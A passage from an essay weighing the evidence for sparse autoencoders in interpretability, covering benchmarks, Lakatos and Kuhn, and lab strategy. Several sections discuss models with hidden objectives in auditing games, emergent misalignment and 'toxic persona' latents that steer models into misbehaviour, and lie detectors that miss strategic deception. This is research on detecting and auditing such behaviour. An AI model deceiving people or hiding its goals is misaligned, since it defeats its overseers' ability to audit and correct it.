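Anthropic's reputation was more closely tied to SAEs. According to Amodei, its founders made interpretability central to the company's direction from the start, and its researchers had written two of the best-known SAE papers. People in that position may keep going because stopping would mean admitting that years of work had led to less than they hoped. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* blamed the long dominance of mechanistic interpretability partly on "genius worship" of Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who helped create the field, but gave no evidence about how Anthropic makes its decisions.

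Anthropic's later conduct counts against this explanation. In 2026 it published a repeat of the auditing game in which an SAE did not reliably help, along with two new methods that need no SAE. A company determined to protect its investment could have withheld that result and developed the new methods more slowly. Google DeepMind's team cut back on SAEs even though it had also spent much of 2024 on them.

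Disappointment can lead a team to abandon a method too quickly after its own project fails, just as a famous success can lead a team to keep one too long. In the exchange with Marks, Nanda said the probing result was only one factor in his change of mind, though a more emotionally salient one. The public record is too thin to show that either mistake happened here.

### How far apart are they?

The two laboratories use SAEs in much the same way. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* still named them as a tool for finding out what caused a particular behaviour, and Anthropic uses them to find leads in its audits. Both have also moved towards other methods. Google DeepMind announced a new strategy, while Anthropic has gradually published alternatives.

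Researchers at the two laboratories also work on shared problems. Three from Anthropic and two from Google DeepMind, including Nanda, co-wrote Sharkey and colleagues' survey of the field, which appeared in a journal in September 2025. One of the three from Anthropic was Jack Lindsey, whose team did the steering work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Nanda has cited in favour of simpler methods.

The main remaining difference is that Anthropic still publishes some research on improving SAEs and trains them on its newest models, while Google DeepMind no longer prioritises such research. This affects how researchers spend their time, but it is a much smaller difference than if one laboratory had abandoned SAEs and the other had made its safety work depend on them.

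Opinions also vary within each laboratory. Nanda said his team disagreed about how much the probing result should count. In the same exchange with Marks, his colleague Arthur Conmy wrote that he had become less optimistic about interpretability in general and had mostly moved to other work. Nanda leaned towards thinking that the field should focus mainly on discovery and generating hypotheses, though he saw good arguments either way.

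Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants something close to a complete and precise scan of a model. Marks, who also works at Anthropic, doubts that exhaustive, highly accurate interpretability would be much more valuable than a rough version, so he is closer to Nanda than to Amodei on this question.

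## What have other studies found for and against sparse autoencoders?

Google DeepMind and Anthropic judged SAEs largely by how well they worked in classification and auditing. Researchers elsewhere have also tested whether SAEs can control what a model writes, whether they find the right concepts when those are already known, and whether they reveal patterns in large collections of text.

### AxBench

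In early 2025 no benchmark compared SAEs directly with other ways of steering a model, so Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built one, *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from the published labels of Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs, so each one had a latent that supposedly represented it.

Some of the rival methods need labelled data. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 replies that contained it, and the researchers compared these with 72 ordinary replies from the model. The detection test also included traps, which were texts that use a related word in another sense. For the concept of river banks, a trap might be a text about savings banks.

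In the steering test, the model answered everyday instructions while the researchers pushed it towards a concept. A language model then gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so one low grade reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0.

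| Method | Detection (0.5 = guessing, 1 = perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one learned direction for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
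| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Difference in means is a contrastive vector, like those Anthropic used, but computed from the averages of many texts.

A latent chosen by its label was a poor detector, scoring 0.695. When the researchers used the training examples to choose the latent instead, the score rose to 0.917, so most of the failure came from the labels rather than the dictionary. But 0.917 is barely better than the 0.914 scored by a classifier that only counts words.

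Choosing the latent this way did not help with steering. SAEs steered better than linear probes but worse than difference in means, and every method did worse than prompting the model to mention the concept. Prompting is a demanding baseline because developers train these models to follow instructions, but it is also the method most people would try first.

The GPT-4o-mini examples cost less than $0.00006 each, so a training set for one concept cost under a cent. This weakens a standard argument for SAEs, which is that they need no labels. A language model can now cheaply write labelled examples of almost any concept that someone can name.

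### Better labels for steering

Wu and colleagues accepted that poor labels partly explained the SAEs' results, since the automatic labels they used often describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead labelled latents using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with topics such as "baseball". They looked for latents that were active on posts with one tag but rarely on others, discarded those that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches.

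With these latents, SAE steering on Gemma 2 9B came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, about 0.6, on several forums. This seems to be the closest anyone came in 2026 to showing that an SAE beats a strong baseline at steering. The paper's subtitle claims that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", but prompting still had the best overall score. Jørgensen and Hansen also took the LoRA score from AxBench, which measured it on different concepts. Prompting scored higher on their concepts than on AxBench's, which suggests that a topic like baseball is easier to work into an answer by any method.

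The better labels probably helped. On the grade for containing the concept, SAE steering almost caught up with prompting, so most of the remaining gap came from damage to the rest of the answer. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" and think it more useful for research than for products. Their method also requires tagged posts, from which anyone could compute a difference in means, but they did not compare the two methods.

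### Do readable latents steer better?

Many researchers have tried to make latents more readable, partly because they believed readable latents would be more useful. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this belief for steering in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured each SAE's readability with an automated score like the one Cunningham and colleagues had used, and its usefulness for steering with AxBench's grades.

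They then compared all 4,005 pairs of SAEs to see whether the more readable one also steered better. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the more readable SAE steers better in every pair, −1 if it steers worse in every pair, and 0 if the two scores are unrelated. The result was 0.298, which means that, ignoring ties, the more readable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs (the share is (1 + τ)/2). The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, where τ was 0.54, and there was no clear link among those with 520 or more active latents.

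To improve steering, Wang and colleagues also selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence about its next token. This improved steering by about 53% on average over the best earlier selection method. When they compared SAEs using these latents, the link between readability and steering performance fell to about zero.

Given this result, a team with rising readability scores cannot assume that its SAEs are becoming much better at steering. The study compared whole SAEs, so it does not show that readable and unreadable latents in the same dictionary steer equally well.

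### Recovering planted features

An SAE that steers poorly may still have found the right concepts, since linear probes also detect concepts well but steer badly. In their ICML paper *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from features they had chosen, to test directly whether SAEs find the right concepts.

The researchers drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them at various strengths. They then trained four current SAE designs, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time. People working on real models don't know the right values for these two settings.

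In the first version of the test, all the features were equally common. The TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the largest entries in each code and sets the rest to zero, recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they accounted for about 67% of the variance in the activations. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent pointing in nearly the same direction.

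In the second version, the most common features appeared in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about three in a million. This is closer to real text, where a few concepts are very common and most are rare. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common. Leaving out a rare feature has almost no effect on an SAE's training loss, because the feature so seldom appears. This is a problem for safety work, since a concept such as a plan to deceive the user may well be rare.

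These results also make good reconstruction scores less reassuring. Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet scored about as well on reconstruction as the SAEs in this study that found almost none of the right features.

Unlike those in a real model, the features in the artificial data were independent of one another, so the test could not show any benefit from Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant for concepts that contain other concepts. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic correlations would only make the task harder. TopK again did best on another team's artificial data, which has such correlations.

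Their data was also unusually crowded, with one active feature for every five dimensions. The SAEs they trained on Gemma 2 2B typically had 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions, or one for every 14. Crowding increases interference, so the test may exaggerate how badly SAEs do on real models.

### Half-random SAEs

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues used another check. They trained SAEs with one half fixed at random, or nearly so, and scored them on the field's usual measures. If a high score on these measures shows that an SAE has learned a model's concepts, a half-random SAE should do much worse than a normal one. They made three kinds:

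- With a frozen decoder, the directions in the dictionary are random and never change, but the encoder trains normally.
- With a frozen encoder, chance largely determines which texts activate each latent, and only the thresholds and the decoder can learn.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction starts at random and can move only a limited distance. Its cosine similarity with its starting point (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) must stay at 0.8 or above.

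These results are for the BatchTopK design on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The last column measures whether changing latents can edit one fact without disturbing others, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
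| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

On readability, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the normal one 0.90.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines "match" normal SAEs. They cite baseline scores of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, against 0.72 for normal SAEs on both. But the probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, and each did clearly worse on the other task. Across all the models, layers and designs they tested this way, the normal SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

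A soft-frozen decoder can also learn more than its name suggests. Suppose a latent starts in a random direction r, at right angles to the direction f of some concept. It can move to 0.8r + 0.6f, which has length one because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Its similarity to r is then 0.8, as the rule requires, but its similarity to f is 0.6, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues are right that such a latent will almost never align closely with a given concept's direction, but it can still learn a good deal about the concept.

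This objection does not remove the whole problem. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which leaves much less room to learn, lowered the editing score only to 0.681. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of the latents had readability scores above 0.7. Each SAE had 73,728 latents, and in a dictionary that large, some will fit almost any concept by chance. One readable latent that detects a concept well is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found how the model represents that concept.

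Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual tests, not as a verdict on SAEs. No one seems to have published a reply so far.

### Searching for unknown concepts

In all of these tests, someone had named or planted the concepts beforehand. *Position*, also an ICML 2026 paper, argues that SAEs are weakest in this setting, which includes detection and steering, where a researcher already has a concept to act on. In discovery, the researcher starts with a question, such as why some headlines attract more readers, and looks for a concept.

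The best evidence for the argument is a 2025 study of hypothesis generation led by Rajiv Movva, who is also a lead author of *Position*. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes the method in three steps:

1. An SAE turns each document's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the whole text, into a sparse code.
2. A statistical model picks the few latents that best predict the outcome, such as the number of clicks on a headline.
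3. A language model compares texts that strongly activate each of these latents with texts that do not, and describes the difference.

The description is the hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests attract more readers. According to *Position*, Movva and colleagues compared this method with the same procedure without the SAE, with asking a language model for hypotheses, and with topic models and counts of short phrases. The SAE method produced more statistically significant hypotheses, and human raters found them more helpful.

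An unreliable latent does much less harm here than in a classifier. Once researchers have a hypothesis in words, they can label every headline for the concept and test the hypothesis without the SAE. Even the "living room" latent that failed on French text could suggest a correct idea about what readers like. Researchers do need to run this second test, because if they check 1,000 latents unrelated to what readers like at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will look significant by chance. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which covers the use of SAEs in social science, therefore pairs hypothesis generation with formal testing.

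The SAE beat several reasonable baselines as a tool for learning about headlines and their readers, but this result does not show that SAEs can reveal how a language model thinks. Some text analysis with SAEs is still useful for AI safety. *Position* cites a study that applied SAEs to the human ratings developers use to train chatbots and found that raters often preferred toxic answers.

Whether a concept is known or unknown also does not fully explain when SAEs succeed. An SAE can suggest only concepts for which it has latents. The 2026 repeat of Anthropic's auditing game was also a search for something unknown, but the SAE lacked the latent that mattered most.

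### Emergent misalignment

OpenAI researchers used an SAE to investigate emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in unrelated areas. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they looked for latents that could produce this behaviour in GPT-4o. Latent number 10 was the most effective at steering the original model towards misalignment.

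They had trained the SAE on the base model's activations on its pretraining data, so they could look up which documents activated this latent most. These were quotations from morally questionable characters. Among jailbreaks, the latent activated most on those that try to make the model play a different character. They called it the "toxic persona" latent. This may explain why the bad behaviour spreads. The narrow training may strengthen a type of character that the model learned in pretraining, and such a character would behave badly in other situations too.

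Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found a similar pattern in four open-weight models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). The bad training strengthened latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened latents for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. Steering single latents made well-behaved models misbehave up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned models almost to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. An independent group found this pattern in other models, so the toxic persona is unlikely to be a quirk of OpenAI's SAE.

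The steering results show that these latents influence behaviour, but they don't show that an SAE is needed to find them. A researcher who has both the original and the misaligned model could steer with the difference between their average activations. They could then read the texts that most activate this direction, as Nanda suggested doing with linear probes. But a single direction would probably mix sarcasm, deception and the loss of the assistant's identity, which the SAE separates.

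### The evidence by task

| Task | Main baselines | How SAEs did |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Linear probes, difference in means | Worse. The gap is small if labelled examples guide the choice of latent, but larger on unfamiliar data. |
| Steering | Prompting, fine-tuning, difference in means | Worse than prompting. With better labels, close to LoRA's score on other concepts. |
| Faithful decomposition | Planted features, half-random SAEs | Most designs missed most planted features. On real models, normal SAEs usually beat half-random ones, often by little. |
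| Suggesting hypotheses about text | Language models, topic models, phrase counts | Better, according to researchers who favour this use. |
| Finding unexpected problems in a model | Semantic search, natural language autoencoders | Mixed, and mostly from one artificial model. |

The evidence against SAEs is strongest for classification, where Wu et al. and Kantamneni et al. reached similar conclusions using hundreds of concepts and many datasets. How far SAEs fall behind in steering depends heavily on how researchers choose and label the latents, but nobody seems to have shown an SAE beating prompting across a broad range of concepts.

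The last task in the table has the fewest fair comparisons, and it is also the one Anthropic relies on SAEs for. A fair test would need many models with different hidden problems, and auditors who do not know what the problems are. Some auditors would have an SAE, and others only contrastive vectors, probes and text search. All the auditors would get the same number of hours, and the time and computing power spent on training and labelling the SAE would have to count against the SAE.

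## Do sparse autoencoders meet Lakatos's conditions for leniency?

Nobody has yet run a fair test of SAEs in audits, so people must decide whether to support them without one. In *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos asked critics to be lenient with programmes in roughly this position, provided they meet certain conditions. The work has to be a research programme rather than a string of unrelated fixes. It has to be "budding", by which he meant that it has not yet had time to show results. It also has to look progressive when considered apart from its rivals, no rival can have superseded it, and its supporters have to admit its failures.

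### A programme or a technique

SAE research has the parts of a research programme in Lakatos's sense. Its central assumptions are that models represent concepts as directions and that only a few concepts are active at a time. Researchers can change the penalty, the dictionary size or the training text without giving up either assumption, and when an SAE fails they usually blame one of these choices first. Their plan was to train larger dictionaries, repair their defects and connect the latents into circuits.

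But many people use SAEs without relying on the assumptions. In the study of headlines, researchers used an SAE to generate hypotheses that they could then test without it, so its latents did not have to be any model's real concepts. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the whole field by its goal of finding falsifiable explanations of the causal mechanisms inside a neural network. By that definition, SAEs are one technique among several, and the field could continue without them.

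If SAEs are only a technique, the case for leniency is weaker. Lakatos gave theories time because a theory can have consequences that nobody has worked out yet. A technique may also improve, but researchers can compare it with the alternatives today, and they have no reason to use a worse tool for years while they wait. Any leniency would then apply to the larger programme that the technique serves.

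A technique can also degenerate, in a sense that Lakatos developed for philosophy before he applied it to science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his example was the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who set out to show how facts partly confirm scientific theories. Each attempt raised smaller problems, whose solutions raised still smaller ones, until Carnap was writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. The work looked healthy because he kept solving problems, but many of those problems existed only because of his own earlier attempts.

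Some SAE research fits this description closely. Shrinkage, absorption and dense latents are problems that researchers have only because they use SAEs. Google DeepMind's team later called its 2024 effort to reduce reconstruction error a tactical mistake. OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment does not fit, because its question came from outside SAE research.

Sparse autoencoders are a research programme for some people and a technique for others. Researchers who hoped for a complete list of a model's concepts were working on a programme, because they needed its central assumptions to be true. An auditor who wants a lead to investigate is using a technique. Lakatos's other conditions apply mainly to the programme.

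### Three years and many people

*Towards Monosemanticity* appeared in October 2023, so the programme is about three years old. Lakatos thought a programme might need decades of theoretical work before it produced its first new facts. His example was the kinetic theory of heat, which explains heat by the motion of atoms. For decades it seemed to lag behind a rival theory that did not involve atoms. It overtook that theory only in 1905, when it explained Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid.

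Some of his cases moved faster. Niels Bohr's early quantum theory of the atom began in 1913, made what Lakatos called breathtaking progress, and was degenerating by about 1924. Three years is a substantial part of a history that lasted about eleven. By the end, its supporters had started to patch it. For instance, when its formula for the spectra of certain molecules failed, they replaced m² with m(m + 1), which fitted the data but explained nothing else.

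Person-years may also be a better unit than calendar years. Lakatos quotes a list of the fourteen main physicists who developed Bohr's theory over those twelve years. The survey by Sharkey and colleagues has more than twenty authors, although it covers all of mechanistic interpretability and not just SAEs. Ten people working for thirty years do as many person-years of work as a hundred people working for three.

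The two are still not equivalent, because some steps depend on earlier ones. A hundred people can try a hundred penalties at once, but they cannot use a good definition of "feature" until somebody finds one. More computing power does not obviously help find one either.

Lakatos wanted leniency for new programmes because they have had little opportunity to show what they can do, which is a reason to count opportunities instead of years. He did not set an age at which a programme stops being young. SAEs are no longer young in classification and steering, where researchers have tested them on hundreds of concepts, but they have had few opportunities in audits.

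### Has a rival overtaken them?

For Lakatos, a rival supersedes a programme by explaining its successes and then predicting further facts. Linear probes can beat SAEs at a task, but they do not explain anything, so they cannot supersede the SAE programme. A probe that works is even mild evidence for one of the assumptions behind SAEs, that concepts correspond to directions, because probes rely on it too.

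Probes also compete with SAEs only where someone can supply labels, but this limits probes less now that language models can easily write labelled examples. The remaining exceptions are mostly concepts that nobody has thought to name, along with cases like Marks's, in which no available label can separate two strategies.

Natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens are moving into the same area as SAEs, the search for concepts that nobody has labelled. Lakatos noticed that rival programmes often begin with different problems and only later compete for the same ones. The first version of Newton's theory of light, for example, dealt with refraction, and the first version of Huygens's dealt with interference. In Anthropic's auditing game, agents with a natural language autoencoder did better than agents with an SAE. This is a real defeat for SAEs, but it comes from one artificial model.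 Neither method explains why SAEs succeeded where they did, so by Lakatos's demanding standard nothing has superseded SAEs yet.

Lakatos also proposed judging a young programme as if its powerful rival did not exist. If the programme would then count as progressive, critics should not abandon it. This test helps separate evidence that SAEs do worse than rival methods from evidence of problems that would remain without those rivals.

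Many of the bad results disappear if we don't compare SAEs with linear probes and prompting. The latents that Wu and colleagues chose with training data were good detectors, and look unimpressive only beside probes and word counts. But other failures don't depend on a comparison with rivals. The "living room" latent does not fire on French text, Anthropic's largest dictionary lacks latents for many of the London boroughs, and most SAE designs miss most of the features that Korznikov and colleagues planted. These failures count against the hope of a complete and accurate decomposition. Lakatos's leniency therefore protects the most ambitious version of the programme least, although that version needs the most time.

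### Do supporters admit the record?

Lakatos allowed people to stay with a losing programme, but he wanted the scores "recorded and publicly displayed at all times". Most SAE researchers have met this condition since 2025. Researchers who had wanted SAEs to win published the comparison on 113 datasets. Anthropic published the repeat of its auditing game, in which an SAE did not reliably help. *Position*, which argues for using SAEs, cites both Google DeepMind's negative results and the benchmark by Wu and colleagues.

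Amodei's essay of April 2025 is the clearest exception, because he treated the number of features found as progress and did not compare SAEs with simpler methods. An essay for the general public does not have to review every experiment, but readers who relied on this one would not have learned that simpler methods were outperforming SAEs.

A more serious complaint concerns the period before 2025. In the comments under *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, a post about the state of the field, one reader wrote that the failure of these methods was unsurprising and that the community should ask why it took so long for anyone to point it out. Calling the failure unsurprising relies on hindsight, since even Google DeepMind's team had expected SAEs to do better than probes on unfamiliar data. But the complaint about timing is fair, given how few careful comparisons with baselines there had been.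 Researchers were not hiding bad results, but Lakatos's rule about honesty does little good when hardly anyone runs the tests.

### New facts and useful tools

The discussion so far has mixed two standards. Lakatos gave a programme credit for predicting new facts, while Google DeepMind judged SAEs in 2025 by whether they were useful. A programme can do well by one standard and badly by the other. An engineer designing a steam engine in 1890 had little use for the kinetic theory, although the theory was right about atoms. So the fact that SAEs lost to a linear probe at detecting harmful requests does not by itself show that SAE research is degenerating.

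*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of Google DeepMind's change of direction, treats understanding a model and changing its behaviour as two separate measures of success. It argues that the second displaces the first, because researchers compare interpretability methods, which must also try to explain something, with baselines that don't have to. The projects that then survive are those that beat the baseline, whether or not anyone learned how the model works.

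This is a reasonable warning to anyone who wants understanding for its own sake, but it would be a better defence of SAEs if they had done well on the first scoreboard. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, lists recoverability, interpretability and utility as separate matters in its subtitle. Recoverability, or whether an SAE finds the right features, has little to do with usefulness, and most designs failed the test of it that used planted features.

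The harmful-requests experiment also tested a prediction, which brings it closer to Lakatos's standard than a test of usefulness alone would be. Smith and colleagues had predicted that SAE probes would generalise better, and they were wrong. How much this counts against the programme depends on whether the prediction follows from the programme's central assumptions, and Marks denied that it does. If he is right, the failure is only weak evidence against the programme, just as a success would have been only weak evidence for it.

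The successes of SAEs raise a similar difficulty, because the theory behind SAEs did not predict most of them. Copernicus's followers predicted that Venus would have phases like the Moon's, and Lakatos counted this in their favour because the theory came before the observation. The theory behind SAEs implies that a model contains readable directions, but not that one of them will represent a toxic persona. OpenAI's researchers found that latent by looking, without a prediction to guide them. Such findings are good evidence that SAEs are a useful instrument, but weaker evidence that the theory is right.

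Lakatos later accepted his colleague Elie Zahar's more generous definition of a new fact, under which a known fact can count as new for a programme if nobody designed the programme to explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of an oddity in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for decades before Einstein explained it. Emergent misalignment would qualify, because nobody invented SAEs to explain it. Other researchers could also check OpenAI's explanation, and Vetter and colleagues found similar persona latents in four other models. This is probably the best case for calling SAE research progressive since 2024.

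This kind of confirmation needs some caution, because large dictionaries make it easy. Lakatos cites the psychologist Paul Meehl, who observed that better experiments in physics make it harder for a theory to pass, while in psychology they often make it easier. SAE research has examples of both. When Kantamneni and colleagues improved their baselines, the test became harder and the apparent advantages of SAEs shrank. But a researcher who predicts that an SAE will have a latent for some concept is more likely to be right with a bigger dictionary, even if the SAE has learned very little, because more latents give more chances of an accidental match. The steering experiments on persona latents are stronger evidence than the labels, since an accidental match would be unlikely to change a model's behaviour so much.

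### Kuhn's crises

Two people in the field have applied Thomas Kuhn's ideas instead of Lakatos's. Kuhn thought that researchers in a mature science share a paradigm, a set of concepts, methods and standards. They solve puzzles within it until the unsolved ones, which he called anomalies, cause a crisis and eventually a new paradigm.

Lee Sharkey, the lead author of the 2025 survey, applied this scheme in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025). He argues that the field inherited its paradigm from computational neuroscience, including the method behind SAEs, which neuroscientists had used since the 1990s. He divides work within that paradigm into two "waves". The first, from about 2012 to 2021, studied individual neurons and had trouble with polysemantic ones. The second began with *Toy Models of Superposition* and turned to SAEs. Sharkey thought the second wave had entered a crisis by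 2025, and that the Google DeepMind result was the final setback that brought it on.

His list of anomalies is more useful than the word "crisis". It includes the lack of a good definition of a feature, the lack of an explanation for the geometric arrangement of features, and uncertainty over how to treat a concept spread across several layers. He adds that the partial solutions do not fit together. This is close to what Lakatos meant by a patched-up programme, which fixes each problem separately, with no common idea behind the fixes. Matryoshka SAEs are a small counterexample, because one change to the loss seemed to reduce both absorption and composition.

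It is harder to tell whether there is a crisis. Sharkey describes it as a feeling he had had for a few months, and he says good work was continuing. Lakatos complained that a crisis in Kuhn's sense is a psychological event, a kind of contagious panic, and a funder should not treat researchers' low spirits as a research finding. Sharkey's own team was also developing a candidate for the next wave, parameter decomposition, which splits up a model's weights instead of its activations. He disclosed this and said the method was not yet ready to count as a third wave.

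In the comments, Adam Shai rewrote part of Sharkey's argument with "activation" in place of "parameter" and found that it read almost as well, so he doubted that the new method was fundamentally different. He also asked what researchers should do differently if Sharkey was right about paradigms. Sharkey replied that he was not sure the question had much practical importance. Kuhn's scheme, like Lakatos's, can therefore be used to describe where a field stands but not to decide whether to leave it.

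Daniel Tan had reached a gloomier conclusion a year earlier in *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* (2024). On Kuhn's account, researchers in a field without a paradigm mostly collect facts at random. The post includes a joke about a quantity that "must be polysemantic" because it rises both when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix. The quantity is evidently entropy, which looks like a jumble only to someone without the concept. An unreadable latent might likewise stand for something real that people have no word for, but a supporter who used this possibility to excuse every unreadable latent would make the programme immune to evidence.

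*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites Lakatos and lists explanatory virtues for judging the field's work. Such a list can help someone compare two explanations, but Lakatos asked whether a whole series of explanations was improving.

### Four review dates

If a funder had committed in 2023 to a single review of SAE research, the verdict would have depended a good deal on the date of the review.

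In May 2024 the funder would have continued the funding, and probably increased it, because Templeton and colleagues had just found readable latents in a commercial model. The attempt had been a risk for the programme, and it succeeded. But the funder would have had almost no evidence about whether SAEs were better than simpler methods, because hardly anyone had compared them.

By March 2025, tests had shown other methods outperforming SAEs at classification and steering. That same month, three teams with SAEs among their tools found the hidden objective in Anthropic's auditing game. This evidence supports cutting funding, especially for research on SAEs for their own sake, but keeping some for audits rather than closing the programme. Google DeepMind's decision was close to this approach.

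A funder reviewing SAEs in December 2025 would have had slightly more evidence in their favour. OpenAI had used them to find the toxic persona, Anthropic had used one in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they had beaten other methods at suggesting hypotheses about text. Google DeepMind had also released Gemma Scope 2 because enough outside researchers wanted SAEs. None of this reversed the poor results on classification and steering. The funder would have had good reason to keep supporting SAEs as a tool for discovery, but not much reason to restore any funding it had cut in March.

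By mid-2026 SAEs looked even less promising. Korznikov and colleagues had published their test with planted features, and the repeated auditing game had weakened the best evidence from 2025. Researchers were still arguing about the measurements, as the title of *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) suggests. In SAEs' favour, Vetter and colleagues had found persona latents in more models, and better labels had improved steering. A funder would have given up on current SAEs as a route to a complete decomposition but could still have paid for their use in investigations.

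Each of the four dates gives a different answer, and Lakatos's standards give no basis for choosing among them, as Feyerabend would point out. But March 2025 was a better time for a review than May 2024, however things turned out. A review in May 2024 could hardly have gone against SAEs, because the tests that might have counted against them did not exist. March 2025 is the first of the four dates at which the evidence could have either supported or counted against SAEs. A funder who is asked to wait longer can therefore ask which test they would be waiting for.

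The sequence is weaker evidence on whether March 2025 was a better time to judge than the later dates. Waiting until December would have made the verdict a little more favourable, and waiting until mid-2026 would have undone much of that, so neither delay would have changed the verdict's general direction. However, the later evidence depends partly on the earlier decision, because Google DeepMind had cut back on the basic research that might have produced a recovery. March 2025 is also chosen with hindsight, because we now know that the bad results arrived then. A funder who had decided in advance to judge in October 2024, a year after *Towards Monosemanticity*, would have learned little more than in May.

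A supporter could also argue that all four dates were too early. One of Lakatos's own cases shows how this can happen. In 1933–34 the physicist Enrico Fermi proposed a theory of beta decay, a form of radioactivity. Lakatos judged that by 1936 the theory had shown no serious sign of progress and that Bohr's public support for it was premature. But it later proved remarkably accurate, and its early trouble came largely from radium E, the only good material then available for the experiment, which turned out to be very unusual.

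Physicists had to wait for artificial radioactive materials before they could test Fermi's theory properly. By March 2025, SAE researchers already had 113 other datasets to check whether detecting harmful requests was a similarly unusual case. SAEs gained no clear advantage on those either, so their classification results can't be excused, as Fermi's theory was, on the grounds that the test case was unusual. Their audit results still can be, because most of the audit evidence comes from one artificial model.

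## How much effort should move to other methods?

When the record is mixed, a laboratory or funder can move some SAE researchers to other methods, but it needs to know how many to move and what they would do instead.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach

By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had come to doubt its whole approach as well as SAEs. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team gave up ambitious interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer a model thoroughly enough to explain how it works. It switched to pragmatic interpretability, which means choosing a safety problem first and then using the simplest method that solves it.

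The team cares most about problems with future models, which nobody can study yet. It therefore picks a "North Star", a goal that would help make those models safe, and then a proxy task, which researchers can measure on today's models. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the North Star. If the North Star is to find hidden goals in a powerful future system, a proxy task might be to find a secret goal that has been given to a current model, as in Anthropic's auditing game.

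Proxy tasks can still mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only to open admissions such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a badly chosen test but miss every model that deceives people strategically.

Once the team has a task, it tries the easy methods first, including prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning. It wants researchers to develop a new method only after the standard ones have failed, but it does not object to complicated methods that demonstrably work, which leaves some room for SAEs. The team was still excited about SAE research aimed at tasks like the auditing game, but noted that many people were already doing it.

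For open-ended research, the team recommends setting a time limit in advance, and aims for two weeks itself. When the time is up, the researchers look for a proxy task that confirms what they think they have found. If they cannot find one, they may extend the limit once but should then move on. In one successful exploration, researchers using SAEs to study why models invent facts came across latents that seemed to track whether the model knew anything about the person or thing in the text. Steering with these latents could make the model invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance, or claim not to know something easy.

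The same post describes a project that such a limit might have ended. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic supervised researchers who began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?" They spent a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent the assistant character. Measurable questions, such as whether strengthening this direction makes a model harder to jailbreak, came only after that. Google DeepMind's team accepts that the project might have led nowhere if the researchers had looked for proxy tasks from the start. It thinks Lindsey's team can use looser rules because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models. That may be true, but most researchers who want another month will also believe they have good judgement.

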